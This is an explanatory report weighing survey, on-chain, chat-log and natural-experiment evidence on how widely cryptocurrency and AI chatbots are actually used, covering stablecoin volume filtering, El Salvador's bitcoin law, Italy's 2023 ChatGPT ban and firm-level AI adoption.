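The Federal Reserve warns that because its survey is online, respondents may be more comfortable with technology than the public is, which could inflate the figure for crypto. Gallup also surveys its panel online. This bias probably raises both figures, so it's unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

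### Did business use of AI level off?

In the autumn of 2025, there was reasonable evidence that AI adoption had stalled. In September, the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data showing that AI use at firms with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12% over the summer. In November, *The Economist* ran an article headlined "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening". That month, a review of the evidence on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2025) noted that only about 10% of firms were using AI. According to the review, AI might still take off, as other technologies had after a slow start, but it had not yet done so.

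The slowdown in the Census data was real, and Allen found it too. But the Census Bureau was then asking whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", so a law firm that used a chatbot for its marketing could truthfully answer no. From mid-November 2025 the bureau asked instead about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17.3% with no matching change in what firms did. Allen calculates that the new wording raised the share in manufacturing by 159%. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

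Later growth has to be measured within the new series. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the Census results, shows the share barely changing at first, from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 17.5% in early February 2026. It then rose in most rounds and reached 24.6% in early October. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) redraws Apollo's chart with the new data and shows use at the largest firms rising from around 30% in February to around 40% in October.

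Willison also noticed that the Census Bureau had changed the wording again. Because of an executive order, it has asked firms since 19 October whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this used to be called AI. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference, but the latest figure is not strictly comparable with those from before the change.

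Other surveys show a similar trend. Gallup's share of employees using AI at work rose by only one point in the last quarter of 2025, to 46%, which is consistent with a pause. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reported 50% in February 2026, and the share reached 53% in August. Canada's survey provides the cleanest check because it kept the narrow wording about producing goods or delivering services. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 12.2% of businesses used AI in the second quarter of 2025 and 19.2% did a year later.

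Firms have also become better at forecasting their use of AI. In the third quarter of 2023 American businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to a government working paper described by TechInformed. By the end of 2025 just over 20% expected to be using it six months later, and just over 21% were. Lichtenberg puts the latest figure 2.3 points above what firms had predicted.

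A sceptic can still fairly say that most AI use is light, although the claim that adoption had stopped was wrong within a few months. Three-quarters of American firms don't report using AI, and five in six employees don't use it every day. Gallup finds that 49% of employees say their organization has brought in AI tools, but only 32% of employees use AI at least a few times a week. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

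## What blockchain records and chat logs show people doing

Surveys depend on what people remember and how they understand the question, but cryptocurrency and AI also leave records of what their users did. Anyone can read a blockchain, which lists the amount, the time and both addresses for every transfer. It does not show who is behind the addresses or why the money moved, so researchers have to guess at people's purposes. A chat log contains the task in the user's own words, but the company that sells the chatbot keeps the log, and outside researchers learn only what the company publishes.

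### How a $200 payment becomes $110,600 of volume

Promoters of stablecoins often cite the total value that moves on blockchains each year, which runs to tens of trillions of dollars. An invented example shows how little of that total may be payments. A woman in Houston sends $200 in stablecoins to her mother in Bogotá through an exchange, a company where people buy, sell and store crypto. The exchange first moves $10,000 from its reserve wallet to the wallet it pays customers from. It then sends $200 to a routing program, which forwards the money to the mother's account at a second exchange, and that exchange moves it into its main wallet. A trading bot also moves the same $5,000 back and forth in 20 transfers. The blockchain records $110,600 in transfers, including one $200 payment.

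To find the real payment, an analyst first removes the exchanges' internal movements (the $10,000 and the $200 sweep), which leaves $100,400. Removing the bot's $100,000 leaves $400. That $400 is a single $200 payment recorded twice because it passed through a middle step, so the analyst counts it once.

McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments*, produced with the blockchain data firm Artemis Analytics, separates payments from other stablecoin transfers across the whole market. It finds about $390 billion of actual payments in 2025, or roughly one dollar in 90 of reported volumes of up to $35 trillion a year. The rest was mainly trading, exchanges moving their own funds, and programs moving the same capital repeatedly.

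The payments company Visa runs a public dashboard and explains its filters in more detail. The data firm Allium Labs supplies labels showing who probably controls each of more than 3 million addresses. Visa uses them to exclude transfers to and from exchanges, the creation and destruction of coins by their issuers, and automated traffic. When one transaction contains several transfers, Visa counts only the largest. It also drops an unlabeled address's transfers once the address has sent more than 1,000 transactions or $10 million within 30 days.

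Visa calls the filters best guesses, and these cut-offs misclassify some users in both directions. A company that pays 1,500 freelancers a month from an unlabeled address looks like a bot, while a trader who spreads orders over 20 wallets can stay under the limits.

The filters still remove most of the volume. Nicolle (2024) reports in *Nearly all stablecoin transactions are from bots and large-scale traders* that in April 2024, when the dashboard was new, $149 billion of about $2.2 trillion remained, or 7%. Rolfe reports in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* that over 30 days in 2026 the filters cut $4.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion, or 24% of the original. Real use may have risen faster than automated trading in those two years, or the labels and filters may have changed.

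Payments make up a minority of stablecoin volume even after filtering. Visa's adjusted total reached a record $1.79 trillion in June 2026, up 63% from May, according to Solana Compass' *Visa Onchain Analytics Reports Record $1.79 Trillion in Adjusted Stablecoin Volume* (2026). Trading can grow that much in a month, unlike wages and shopping. The Boston Consulting Group's *Total Adjusted Stablecoin Transaction Value* divides its own filtered total for 2025 into about $1.5 trillion of investment and trading, $1.1 trillion of exchange activity and $350 billion to $550 billion of payments.

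| What is counted, 2025 | Estimate | Share of McKinsey's raw total |
|---|---|---|
| Every stablecoin transfer on public blockchains | McKinsey: up to $35 trillion | 100% |
| Transfers left after removing bots and internal movements | BCG: about $3 trillion | About 9% |
| Payments | McKinsey: $390 billion; BCG: $350 billion to $550 billion | 1% to 1.6% |

Small transfers are not necessarily payments either. Visa's *Stablecoins* reports that about 1.3 billion transactions in 2025, more than half of those not made by bots, were small enough to be ordinary retail purchases. But BCG counts only about 650 million payments of any size that year. If BCG is right, at least half of the small transfers were not payments.

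### What the estimates agree on, and who paid for them

Payments have kept growing. Allium estimates that they totaled $401 billion to $527 billion from January to August 2026, 42% to 63% more than in the same months of 2025. At the same average monthly rate, the full year would total $600 billion to $790 billion. Allium's low and high estimates for January to August differ by $126 billion, about a third of McKinsey's estimate for all of 2025.

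The details are less certain than the totals. McKinsey estimates that payments between businesses made up nearly 60% of the 2025 total and had grown 733% in a year, while BCG estimates a share of about 40% and growth of 65% a year. Such different growth rates suggest that which transfers count as business payments depends heavily on the analyst's rules. The two firms also use different figures for global payments. McKinsey counts about $2 quadrillion a year, which puts the stablecoin share at 0.02%. BCG counts $200 trillion, which would make the share about ten times larger but still below 0.3%.

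These measurements are also not independent. Visa, Artemis, Allium and Castle Island Ventures, a crypto investment firm, agreed on the dashboard's method, and Artemis also did the analysis for McKinsey. All of them have a commercial interest in the subject. Artemis and Allium sell blockchain data, the consultancies advise banks on whether to offer stablecoins, and Castle Island profits if crypto companies do well. Visa could lose card fees to stablecoins or earn new fees by connecting stablecoins to its cards. Ledger Insights, a trade publication, wondered why Visa was publishing the figures and had earlier considered whether Visa might launch its own stablecoin.

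The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) has the opposite interest, since it is owned by central banks, whose money competes with stablecoins. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) says that current stablecoins fall short on the basic properties of money and threaten financial integrity. It estimates total volume in 2025 at $28 trillion, which is lower than McKinsey's estimate, and finds that use is concentrated in crypto trading, according to The Full FX's *BIS*. A separate BIS paper concludes that removing bots, internal exchange transfers and fake trades leaves about 1% of raw volume, as Ledger Insights' *BIS maps how $ stablecoins could drain emerging market savings* reports. Because crypto investors and the BIS have opposing interests, their agreement on roughly 1% carries some weight, although they may be using data from the same few firms.

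### Bitcoin's change and exchanges' fake trades

Bitcoin's records also inflate volume because of how the software handles change. Someone who holds 10 bitcoins in one lump and pays out 0.1 has to spend the whole lump. The software sends 0.1 to the recipient and 9.9 back to the payer, usually at a new address, and the blockchain records 10 bitcoins moving. People who want to hide their holdings may also pass coins through long chains of their own addresses, which adds to the recorded volume.

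In *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market* (2021), finance professors Igor Makarov and Antoinette Schoar grouped addresses that the same owner appeared to control, linked many of the groups to known exchanges and other businesses, and discarded transfers from owners to themselves. They found that about 90% of the volume had no economic meaning. About three-quarters of the rest involved exchanges or similar businesses such as trading desks, so most of the real volume came from trading and storing bitcoin.

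*Temporal and Geographical Analysis of Real Economic Activities in the Bitcoin Blockchain* (2023), a later study with its own filters, finds that the total volume of bitcoin transactions rose again after the crash of early 2018, but genuine payments stayed flat. Most of these payments went to large entities, and many individuals were using exchanges much as they would use a retail bank.

Most trading happens inside exchanges and never reaches a blockchain, because an exchange can match buyers with sellers in its own database. The only record is the exchange's own report. Exchanges have a reason to exaggerate their volume, since a higher figure moves them up the rankings that new customers consult. Wash trading, which means trading with oneself to make a market look busy, leaves the trader's holdings unchanged apart from any fees, and an exchange that does it on its own platform pays no fees.

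Lin William Cong, Xi Li and colleagues looked for wash trading in *Crypto Wash Trading* (2023), using trades from 29 exchanges in 2019. One test relied on Benford's law, which holds that in many natural sets of numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern. A second test looked for the round amounts people tend to trade, such as 1 bitcoin instead of 0.9713, and a third checked whether very large trades were as rare as they are in other financial markets. The regulated exchanges passed, and many of the unregulated ones failed.

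To estimate how much of the trading was fake, the researchers compared unregulated exchanges with regulated ones. Suppose customers on regulated exchanges trade $3 in uneven amounts for every $1 in round amounts. An unregulated exchange that reports $100 million in trades, $10 million of it in round amounts, should then have about $30 million in uneven amounts. The other $60 million is probably wash trading by programs that don't round their trades. By this method, wash trades averaged more than 70% of the volume that unregulated exchanges reported.

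The method assumes that, without fake trades, customers of unregulated exchanges would trade like those of regulated ones. Real traders using automated programs also trade in uneven amounts, so some of the excess may have been real. The data are seven years old, and the share today could be higher or lower. But market-wide trading figures from those years were clearly a poor guide to how many people were trading.

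### Dollars for people whose own money is failing

The strongest argument for crypto is its use outside the United States. Savers in Argentina or Nigeria who expect their currency to lose value may want dollars but be unable to get them from a bank. Anyone with a phone can hold stablecoins instead, and relatives abroad can send them at any hour. About 98% of stablecoins, by value, are denominated in dollars. *The impact of stablecoins on the international monetary and financial system* (2026), a BIS publication, argues that stablecoins are most likely to matter in unstable economies, where people could use them for both saving and payments.

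The timing of the growth also supports this case. The Federal Reserve's surveys show Americans' crypto investment rising and falling with prices, but stablecoin payments rose strongly in 2026, during bitcoin's longest slide and while the total supply of stablecoins grew by only 0.4%. Allium also finds that the number of payments rose faster than their total value, so the average payment shrank. This would be expected if more ordinary people and small businesses were using stablecoins, and it is hard to explain by speculation because the coins' price is fixed.

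Cross-border payments are growing fastest. FXC Intelligence (2026), which tracks international payments, worked with Allium on a dataset of about 2.1 billion transactions since 2024. They removed exchange deposits and intermediate steps, then used location data on five blockchains to find payments that crossed a border. Allium's *How Big Is Stablecoins' Share of Cross-Border Payments?* (2026) reports that stablecoins carried 0.95% of the value that people sent to other people across borders. Cross-border stablecoin payment volume had grown about 64% in a year, compared with 9% for conventional money. If both rates lasted five years, the 0.95% share would reach about 7%, though growth of 64% seldom lasts that long.

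McKinsey's regional figures seem to contradict the story about failing currencies. Asia sent about $245 billion of the 2025 payments, almost all of it from Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, none of which has a currency crisis. North America sent $95 billion, Europe $50 billion, and Latin America and Africa less than $1 billion each.

Those figures understate stablecoin use in poorer countries by an unknown amount. McKinsey assigns each payment to the place it was sent from, so $200 sent from Houston to Bogotá counts as North American. Someone who keeps savings in stablecoins and rarely spends them hardly appears in payment data at all. A transfer between two customers of the same exchange may be recorded only in the exchange's database. Analysts also have to guess where a wallet is located. So the records don't establish whether stablecoins are widely used as everyday money in high-inflation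 countries. They do show that people and firms in rich financial centers account for most of the payments analysts can see.

Some of that use helps businesses get paid faster or avoid bank charges. But the average stablecoin was used in a payment only about 1.3 times in 2025, when payments totaled $390 billion and supply was about $300 billion.

### What people ask ChatGPT

The largest study of chatbot logs is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). Six of the seven researchers worked for OpenAI, which let them use data that no outsider has. The team sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025.

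No researcher read the messages. A program first removed personal details such as names. An OpenAI model then sorted each message into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, because a message like "10 more" is unclear on its own. The researchers checked the sorting against human judgments on public conversations that users had agreed to share. To study occupations, they had a contractor match about 130,000 users to public employment data in a closed system, which returned results only for groups of at least 100 people.

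Three kinds of request made up about 77% of messages. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice and workout plans, accounted for 29%, including 10% for tutoring and teaching. Seeking information, which is similar to web search, had grown from 14% to 24% in a year, while writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. About two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or summarize text the user supplied. Programming and personal relationships get much of the public discussion of chatbots, but only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming and 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection.

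The split between work and private life changed a great deal:

| Messages per day on consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to paid work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not related to paid work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8 times |

Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled, but private use grew faster. This was mainly because existing users changed what they asked, rather than because new users behaved differently. Most work messages were requests to produce something, and about 40% involved writing.

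Several choices in the study push the work share down. It left out business and enterprise plans, which firms buy for their staff, and by mid-2025 many programmers had moved to separate coding tools. School assignments count as private use because the researchers asked the model only about paid employment. They also left out users who gave their age as under 18, had opted out of sharing their data, or were not logged in. The 27% therefore covers only adults' consumer accounts, and the true share across all of OpenAI's products was probably higher.

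### Claude conversations by the hour

The latest edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's recurring study of Claude, samples conversations continuously instead of for a single week, so it can track use by day and hour (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, and the rest was work and coursework. Claude's users were therefore more focused on work than ChatGPT's consumer users were a year earlier. This fits their occupations, since about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's linked survey had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers.

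Requests in the chat logs follow mealtimes and tax deadlines, which suggests that they come from people rather than bots. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average, and email drafting peaked at 10 to 11 a.m. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and they dropped sharply on 16 April.

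Claude produced some identifiable output in 93% of conversations. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). These figures cover Claude's chat product and its office assistant, Cowork, but not Claude Code, the programming tool. By contrast, data analysis made up a third of the 207,049 sessions in a November study of how scientists use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

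Both companies chose the questions and the samples, and both used their own models to sort the conversations, so anything the models missed could also be missing from the results. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that data on real use is concentrated in a handful of labs. It let three outside groups design studies of Claude, though its own staff collected the data. By contrast, crypto's critics can check a company's claim about on-chain volume without permission.

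A chat log also shows what someone asked for, but not whether the answer helped. A user who asks for a summary, finds errors and rewrites it by hand leaves much the same record as one who is happy with it.

### A billion users and a hundred million payers

OpenAI counted 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in July 2025 and more than 900 million in February 2026. It passed a billion active users that July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By 2 December it claimed about 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, according to Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026).

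These figures count accounts. According to Chatterji and colleagues, each email address is a logged-in user, so a person with a work address and a private one counts twice. For people who don't log in, OpenAI counts browsers, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week counts as two users. No published figure measures this overlap. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated the app's monthly users at a billion in June. Monthly totals run higher than weekly ones, but this estimate leaves out people who use only the website, so it is broadly consistent with OpenAI's weekly count. Pew's finding that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT comes from a random sample of people and does not rely on OpenAI's records.

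The number of paying ChatGPT subscribers, including those on business plans, rose roughly 70% between February and December, from about 59 million to 100 million. Some reports said it had doubled from the 50 million OpenAI announced in February. Kowalski (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*, points out that February's figure covered only consumers, while December's includes business plans. OpenAI also had more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to Search Engine Land. The share of users who pay rose from about one in 15 to one in 12.

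Subscribers may also be paying less. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that, at the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that its $8 plan would draw in new users and lead tens of millions of people on the $20 plan to downgrade. If 50 million people pay $20 a month, OpenAI collects $1 billion a month. If 30 million pay $20 and 70 million pay $8, the number of payers doubles but revenue rises by only 16%, to $1.16 billion. The total of just over 100 million, business customers included, also suggests that OpenAI was going to miss its forecast of 122 million consumer subscribers.

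### Free access, rewards and bots

Eleven in twelve ChatGPT users pay nothing, and OpenAI bears the cost of answering them. Free access makes the user count a weak measure of how much people value the product, because someone may ask a free chatbot something they would not pay to know. But people who try a free product out of curiosity also tend to stop using it, and the logs can be used to check whether that happened. Chatterji and colleagues tracked users grouped by sign-up date. The earliest group used ChatGPT somewhat less during 2023, but their use began growing again in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was higher than ever. Messages per user had also risen in every later group.

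Some crypto projects subsidize use by giving free tokens to wallets that have used their service, so people open dozens of wallets and move money between them to collect more. This makes it hard to tell a returning customer from a new one, so researchers can't follow a group of users over time as they can with chatbot accounts.

Automated activity now affects AI usage figures too. A user can give one instruction to an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps, and the agent may process hundreds of times as much text as a chat would. Totals of text processed are therefore becoming as unreliable as raw stablecoin volume, because in both cases a program can generate an enormous amount of activity for one person. Counts of weekly users and subscribers are harder to inflate this way. Even if half of ChatGPT's weekly accounts were duplicates, about 600 million people would remain,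 whereas only about 1% of stablecoin volume remains as payments after filters remove bots and internal transfers.

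## What happened when access was given or taken away

Surveys and logs record what people do with a tool, but not what they would have done without it. Someone who opens ChatGPT every day might manage just as well with a search engine. Adoption trends can't show whether they would, because price, publicity, employers' expectations and the product itself all change over the same months. When a government suddenly hands out a tool or blocks it, access changes almost overnight while the public mood stays about the same, so what people do next is better evidence of how much they want the tool itself.

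### El Salvador's bitcoin wallet

On 7 September 2021 El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender. The law required every business to accept it and let people pay taxes with it. The government also launched Chivo Wallet, an app that held both bitcoin and US dollars, which have been the country's currency since 2001. Users could exchange or send either currency without a fee. Anyone who downloaded the app received $30 in bitcoin, almost four days' pay at the minimum wage for farm workers. Gas stations gave a discount to drivers who paid with the app.

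The government published little about the results, so Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten ran their own survey for *Are Cryptocurrencies Currencies?* (2022), later published in *Science* (Alvarez et al., 2023). In February 2022, five months after the launch, interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,800 households in person. A phone or online survey would have missed many people who couldn't use the app because they had no phone or internet connection.

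About 68% of adults had heard of Chivo and about 53% had downloaded it, most of them for the $30 bonus. Only about 20% of adults kept using the app after spending the bonus, and fewer than 10% kept using it for bitcoin. Four in ten downloads took place in the first month, and there were almost none in 2022. Among those who kept using the app, the median user sent one payment a month in dollars and none in bitcoin.

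The people who stayed were mostly young, educated men with bank accounts. NBER's *El Salvador's Experiment with Bitcoin as Legal Tender*, a summary of the study, points out that the government had a different group in mind. The president had promised to help people without bank accounts, who made up more than 70% of the respondents.

Among people who had heard of the app but not tried to download it, the most common reason was that they preferred cash, followed by distrust. Alvarez and colleagues suspect that both answers reflect a wish for privacy, since users had to identify themselves, but people may also prefer cash because it already works everywhere. More than half of respondents said their main reason for not using bitcoin was that they didn't understand or trust it, while fewer than 10% mentioned its unstable price.

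Few firms used bitcoin either. Only about 20% accepted it, although the law required all of them to, and 11.4% had made any sales in it. Of the firms that had, 88% converted the money into dollars. A survey by the country's chamber of commerce found that a similar share of businesses, 13.9%, had made sales in bitcoin.

By early 2022, only a small share of remittances, the money that relatives abroad send home, went through digital wallets, even though remittances make up more than 60% of some households' income and the Chivo app charged nothing. The central bank's figures show that remittances through digital wallets jumped in September and October 2021 and then declined. They made up 1.6% of all remittances in February 2022 and 1.45% in March, counting both dollars and bitcoin.

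In January 2025, after agreeing to a $1.4 billion loan from the International Monetary Fund, El Salvador changed the law so that private businesses could refuse bitcoin. About four in five already refused it in 2022 despite the law, so the change probably made little difference to shoppers.

El Salvador is a weak test of whether stablecoins help people in countries with failing currencies, because Salvadorans were already paid in dollars. It is a fairer test of bitcoin as everyday money, because the government had removed the fees, paid people to join and ordered shops to take part. People who had both currencies in the same app still mostly chose dollars.

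### Waiting for everyone else to join

Crypto's supporters attribute slow adoption to network effects, which is a reasonable explanation. A payment system becomes more useful to each person as more people join. If one shopper in five wants to pay with bitcoin, one shop in five accepts it, and shoppers choose shops at random, only one purchase in 25 can be made in bitcoin. If both shares double, four in 25 can. While the shares are low, shoppers have little reason to install a bitcoin app and shops have little reason to accept bitcoin, so a payment system that everyone would like might never get started.

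Alvarez and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people how many of their close friends and relatives had the app. People whose friends and relatives had all downloaded it were 25 percentage points more likely to have tried to download it themselves than people with no friends or relatives who had. Those whose friends and relatives all used it regularly were about 31 points more likely to keep using it after spending the bonus. The researchers left out people who had first heard of Chivo from friends or family, so that the result would reflect the value of having someone to pay rather than word of mouth. Friends tend to have similar tastes, which may account for part of the effect, though allowing for age, education and sex hardly changed it.

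Anyone who could receive bitcoin through Chivo could also receive dollars. Because the two had the same network, network effects don't explain why people preferred dollars to bitcoin.

Few users valued the service enough to pay much for it. The median respondent would have paid five cents to convert bitcoin into dollars and $1 to withdraw $100 from a Chivo cash machine. Bitcoin machines elsewhere charged an average of about 8.5%. The researchers concluded that people would not use the wallet without the subsidies. Five months is a short trial for a payment system, and people might have paid more to use a larger network. But downloads had already stopped, so the network wasn't going to grow by itself.

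### A hundred dollars for every MIT student

The other crypto giveaway was smaller and better controlled. In the fall of 2014, researchers offered all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $100 in bitcoin. To get it, students had five days to join a waiting list, fill in a survey and create a wallet. About 3,100 did so, according to MIT News, which means almost a third passed up the money.

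Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *When Early Adopters Don't Adopt*, used the giveaway to study how technologies spread. They identified the students naturally inclined to try new things first and randomly chose some of them to receive their bitcoin later than their classmates. The delay is therefore the only systematic difference between those students and the early adopters who got their bitcoin on time.

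The early adopters who had to wait were more likely to cash out their bitcoin, and the students around them then became more likely to cash out too. Catalini and Tucker think that early adopters want to feel distinctive and lose interest in a technology once everyone else has it.

Some students dropped bitcoin because a roommate had received it first, which suggests that they had little practical need for it. A student who relied on it to pay for things would probably have kept it.

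Catherine Tucker said in 2017 that more than half of the undergraduates had kept their bitcoin, possibly hoping that the price would rise further. By then the original $100 was worth more than $700. Keeping it was a good decision, but the students were holding it as an investment rather than using it. Most American crypto owners also described their holdings to the Federal Reserve as an investment.

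### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected and processed personal data. OpenAI cut off users in Italy from 31 March to 28 April (*Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans*, 2024). ChatGPT was four months old and made far more mistakes than the tools of 2026. In one test from that period, 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong.

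The ban was useful to researchers because the authority imposed it for privacy reasons unrelated to what Italian programmers were doing. Many programmers work on public projects on GitHub, a website that stores code and records every change with its date. Three studies used a method called difference-in-differences to compare Italians with programmers in nearby countries. Suppose Italian programmers averaged 50 contributions a month before the ban and 48 during it, a fall of 4%. Over the same period, French programmers went from 40 to 41, a rise of 2.5%. If the Italians would otherwise have followed the French trend, the ban cut their output by about 6% (0.96 ÷ 1.025 = 0.937).

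| Study | Programmers | Time after the ban began | Main result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | About 8,000, in Italy, Austria and France | First two working days | About 50% fewer software releases among those who listed an employer or other organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | More than 36,000, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | First four working days | No clear change overall; less experienced users slightly more active |
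| Bonabi and colleagues (2025) | 88,022, in Italy, France and Portugal | Four weeks of ban and four weeks after | 6.4% less output during the ban, and 15.2% less among novices |

The 50% figure is the most dramatic and the least reliable. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky counted releases, which are finished versions of a program that others can download. About 2.4% of users published one on a typical day, and that fell to about 1.2% in the first two working days of the ban. The effect was gone by the third working day, and the researchers found no clear change in total activity.

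Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more programmers and used broader measures. Overall output didn't change, apart from a small drop in the number of reported problems programmers resolved. Without ChatGPT, people with newer GitHub accounts were 8% to 9% more likely to produce something on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to wrong answers they couldn't recognize, though they say ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

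Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. Output fell during the ban and returned to normal afterwards. The whole loss came from the least experienced quarter of users, who had not fully recovered four weeks later. The researchers argue that a few days is too short to judge software work. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two studies already differ on the first week, when Bonabi and colleagues found output almost 8% lower. The studies also define beginners differently and use different comparison countries.

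The weekly results are also uneven, with output clearly lower only in the first and fourth weeks of the ban. The fourth week included Italy's national holiday on Tuesday 25 April. The researchers adjusted for the number of working days but could not see who had also taken the Monday off.

Bonabi and colleagues also count a 9.6% rise in reviews, bug reports and discussion after the ban as a benefit of access to ChatGPT. But these activities hadn't fallen during the ban, and they ended up higher than before it, when Italians had the same access, so something else probably contributed to the rise. Together, the three studies suggest that losing access to an early version of ChatGPT did programmers little harm on average, but they don't settle whether access helped or hurt beginners.

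Many people still wanted access. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google's index of Italian searches about VPNs was 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the trend in other EU countries would predict. Over the week, it averaged about 21 points higher. Use of a hard-to-block entry route to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%.

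A search doesn't prove that anyone got around the ban, and some of the extra VPN and Tor users may have had other reasons for using those tools. People who got around the ban kept using ChatGPT, which makes the measured effects on output smaller than the effect of losing it completely. Programmers could also still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, so the ban doesn't show what happens when people work without any AI.

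### Analysts, investors and outages

In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues report that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and that their writing showed fewer signs of AI. The comparison was with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, so news about those companies can't explain the difference.

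Their earlier working paper, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that bid-ask spreads also widened. A spread is the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, and it tends to widen when dealers worry that other traders know more than they do. Spreads widened most for companies that few analysts covered, where a chatbot may have been making up for the lack of analysis.

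Share prices moved much more than programmers' output did. Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI did about 8.7% worse than comparison companies, according to Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an asset manager's summary of the working paper. WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023) reports that new, small and technology-minded firms did 6.8% to 7.1% worse than larger, established ones. A month without a chatbot is unlikely to have cost any company that much, but investors didn't know the ban would last only a month, and they may have feared stricter rules. The price changes therefore measure what investors expected of AI, and investors can easily get carried away, as the section on company names showed.

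Outages are a better test in one respect, because they happen repeatedly and unpredictably. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) studied eight ChatGPT outages, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies that had just released news and for those with many professional shareholders who trade often.

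Cheng and colleagues also found that prices reflected information better in the long run when investors used ChatGPT. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that share prices took longer to absorb news during outages. Its model also predicts that the benefit will shrink if too many investors rely on the same tools, because they will make the same mistakes at the same time.

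### Why joining and losing are different tests

Salvadorans' lack of interest in crypto when their government paid them to use it is hard to compare with Italians' rush to get around a ban on ChatGPT, because the two policies affected different groups. El Salvador's bonus reached everyone, including people who had never wanted bitcoin. Italy's ban affected only people who had already chosen ChatGPT, who were bound to miss it more than the average Italian. A ban on crypto trading or online poker would probably also send people looking for VPNs. Efforts to get around a ban show that people want something, but not that it benefits them.

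A sudden loss also disrupts routines, so it can make a tool look more valuable than it is. If a city closes a bridge without warning, commuters will be late for a week even if another bridge is just as good. A giveaway can make a tool look less valuable than it is, because people need time to learn what a new tool is for.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked frequent users in South Korea, mostly students, to go without AI chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Ten people completed the study. They found searching the web laborious, accepted lower standards in their writing, and put some tasks off until the study was over. One, a junior developer, reported being unable to catch a bug without help. They also felt that the work they did alone was more their own and that they understood it better, and all ten thought AI had held back their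 skills. The researchers chose people who relied heavily on AI, so the study is weak evidence of how common such reliance is.

The two technologies still differ in whether they need other people to join. A chatbot can summarize a document for its only user in town, while a payment app is useless to a person with nobody to pay. Chatbots may have a weaker social effect, since several of the Korean participants said they felt they had to use AI because everyone else did. But that pressure comes after a tool has become common, whereas a payment system needs other users from the start.

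Better tests would give AI to people who hadn't asked for it, as El Salvador did with bitcoin, and choose them at random, as the MIT researchers did when they decided who had to wait. Some employers have come close by giving AI tools to part of their staff and comparing the results.

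## Whether using the tool pays off at work

An employer can't learn much from comparing staff who use an AI tool with those who don't. The quickest and keenest employees often try new tools first, and they would probably have done more work anyway. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning the tool by lottery. With enough people, the two groups will have about the same talent, experience and enthusiasm, so if one does clearly better, the tool is the only likely reason.

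Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day trial of this kind at a large Indian IT company. A computer assigned 849 employees to work without AI, 2,977 to a weaker coding assistant and 2,980 to a stronger one. Each had two sessions of seven programming tasks, which the researchers graded with tests the employees couldn't see. The team registered its hypotheses on the day the experiment began, so it can't pick the most favorable comparison after seeing the results.

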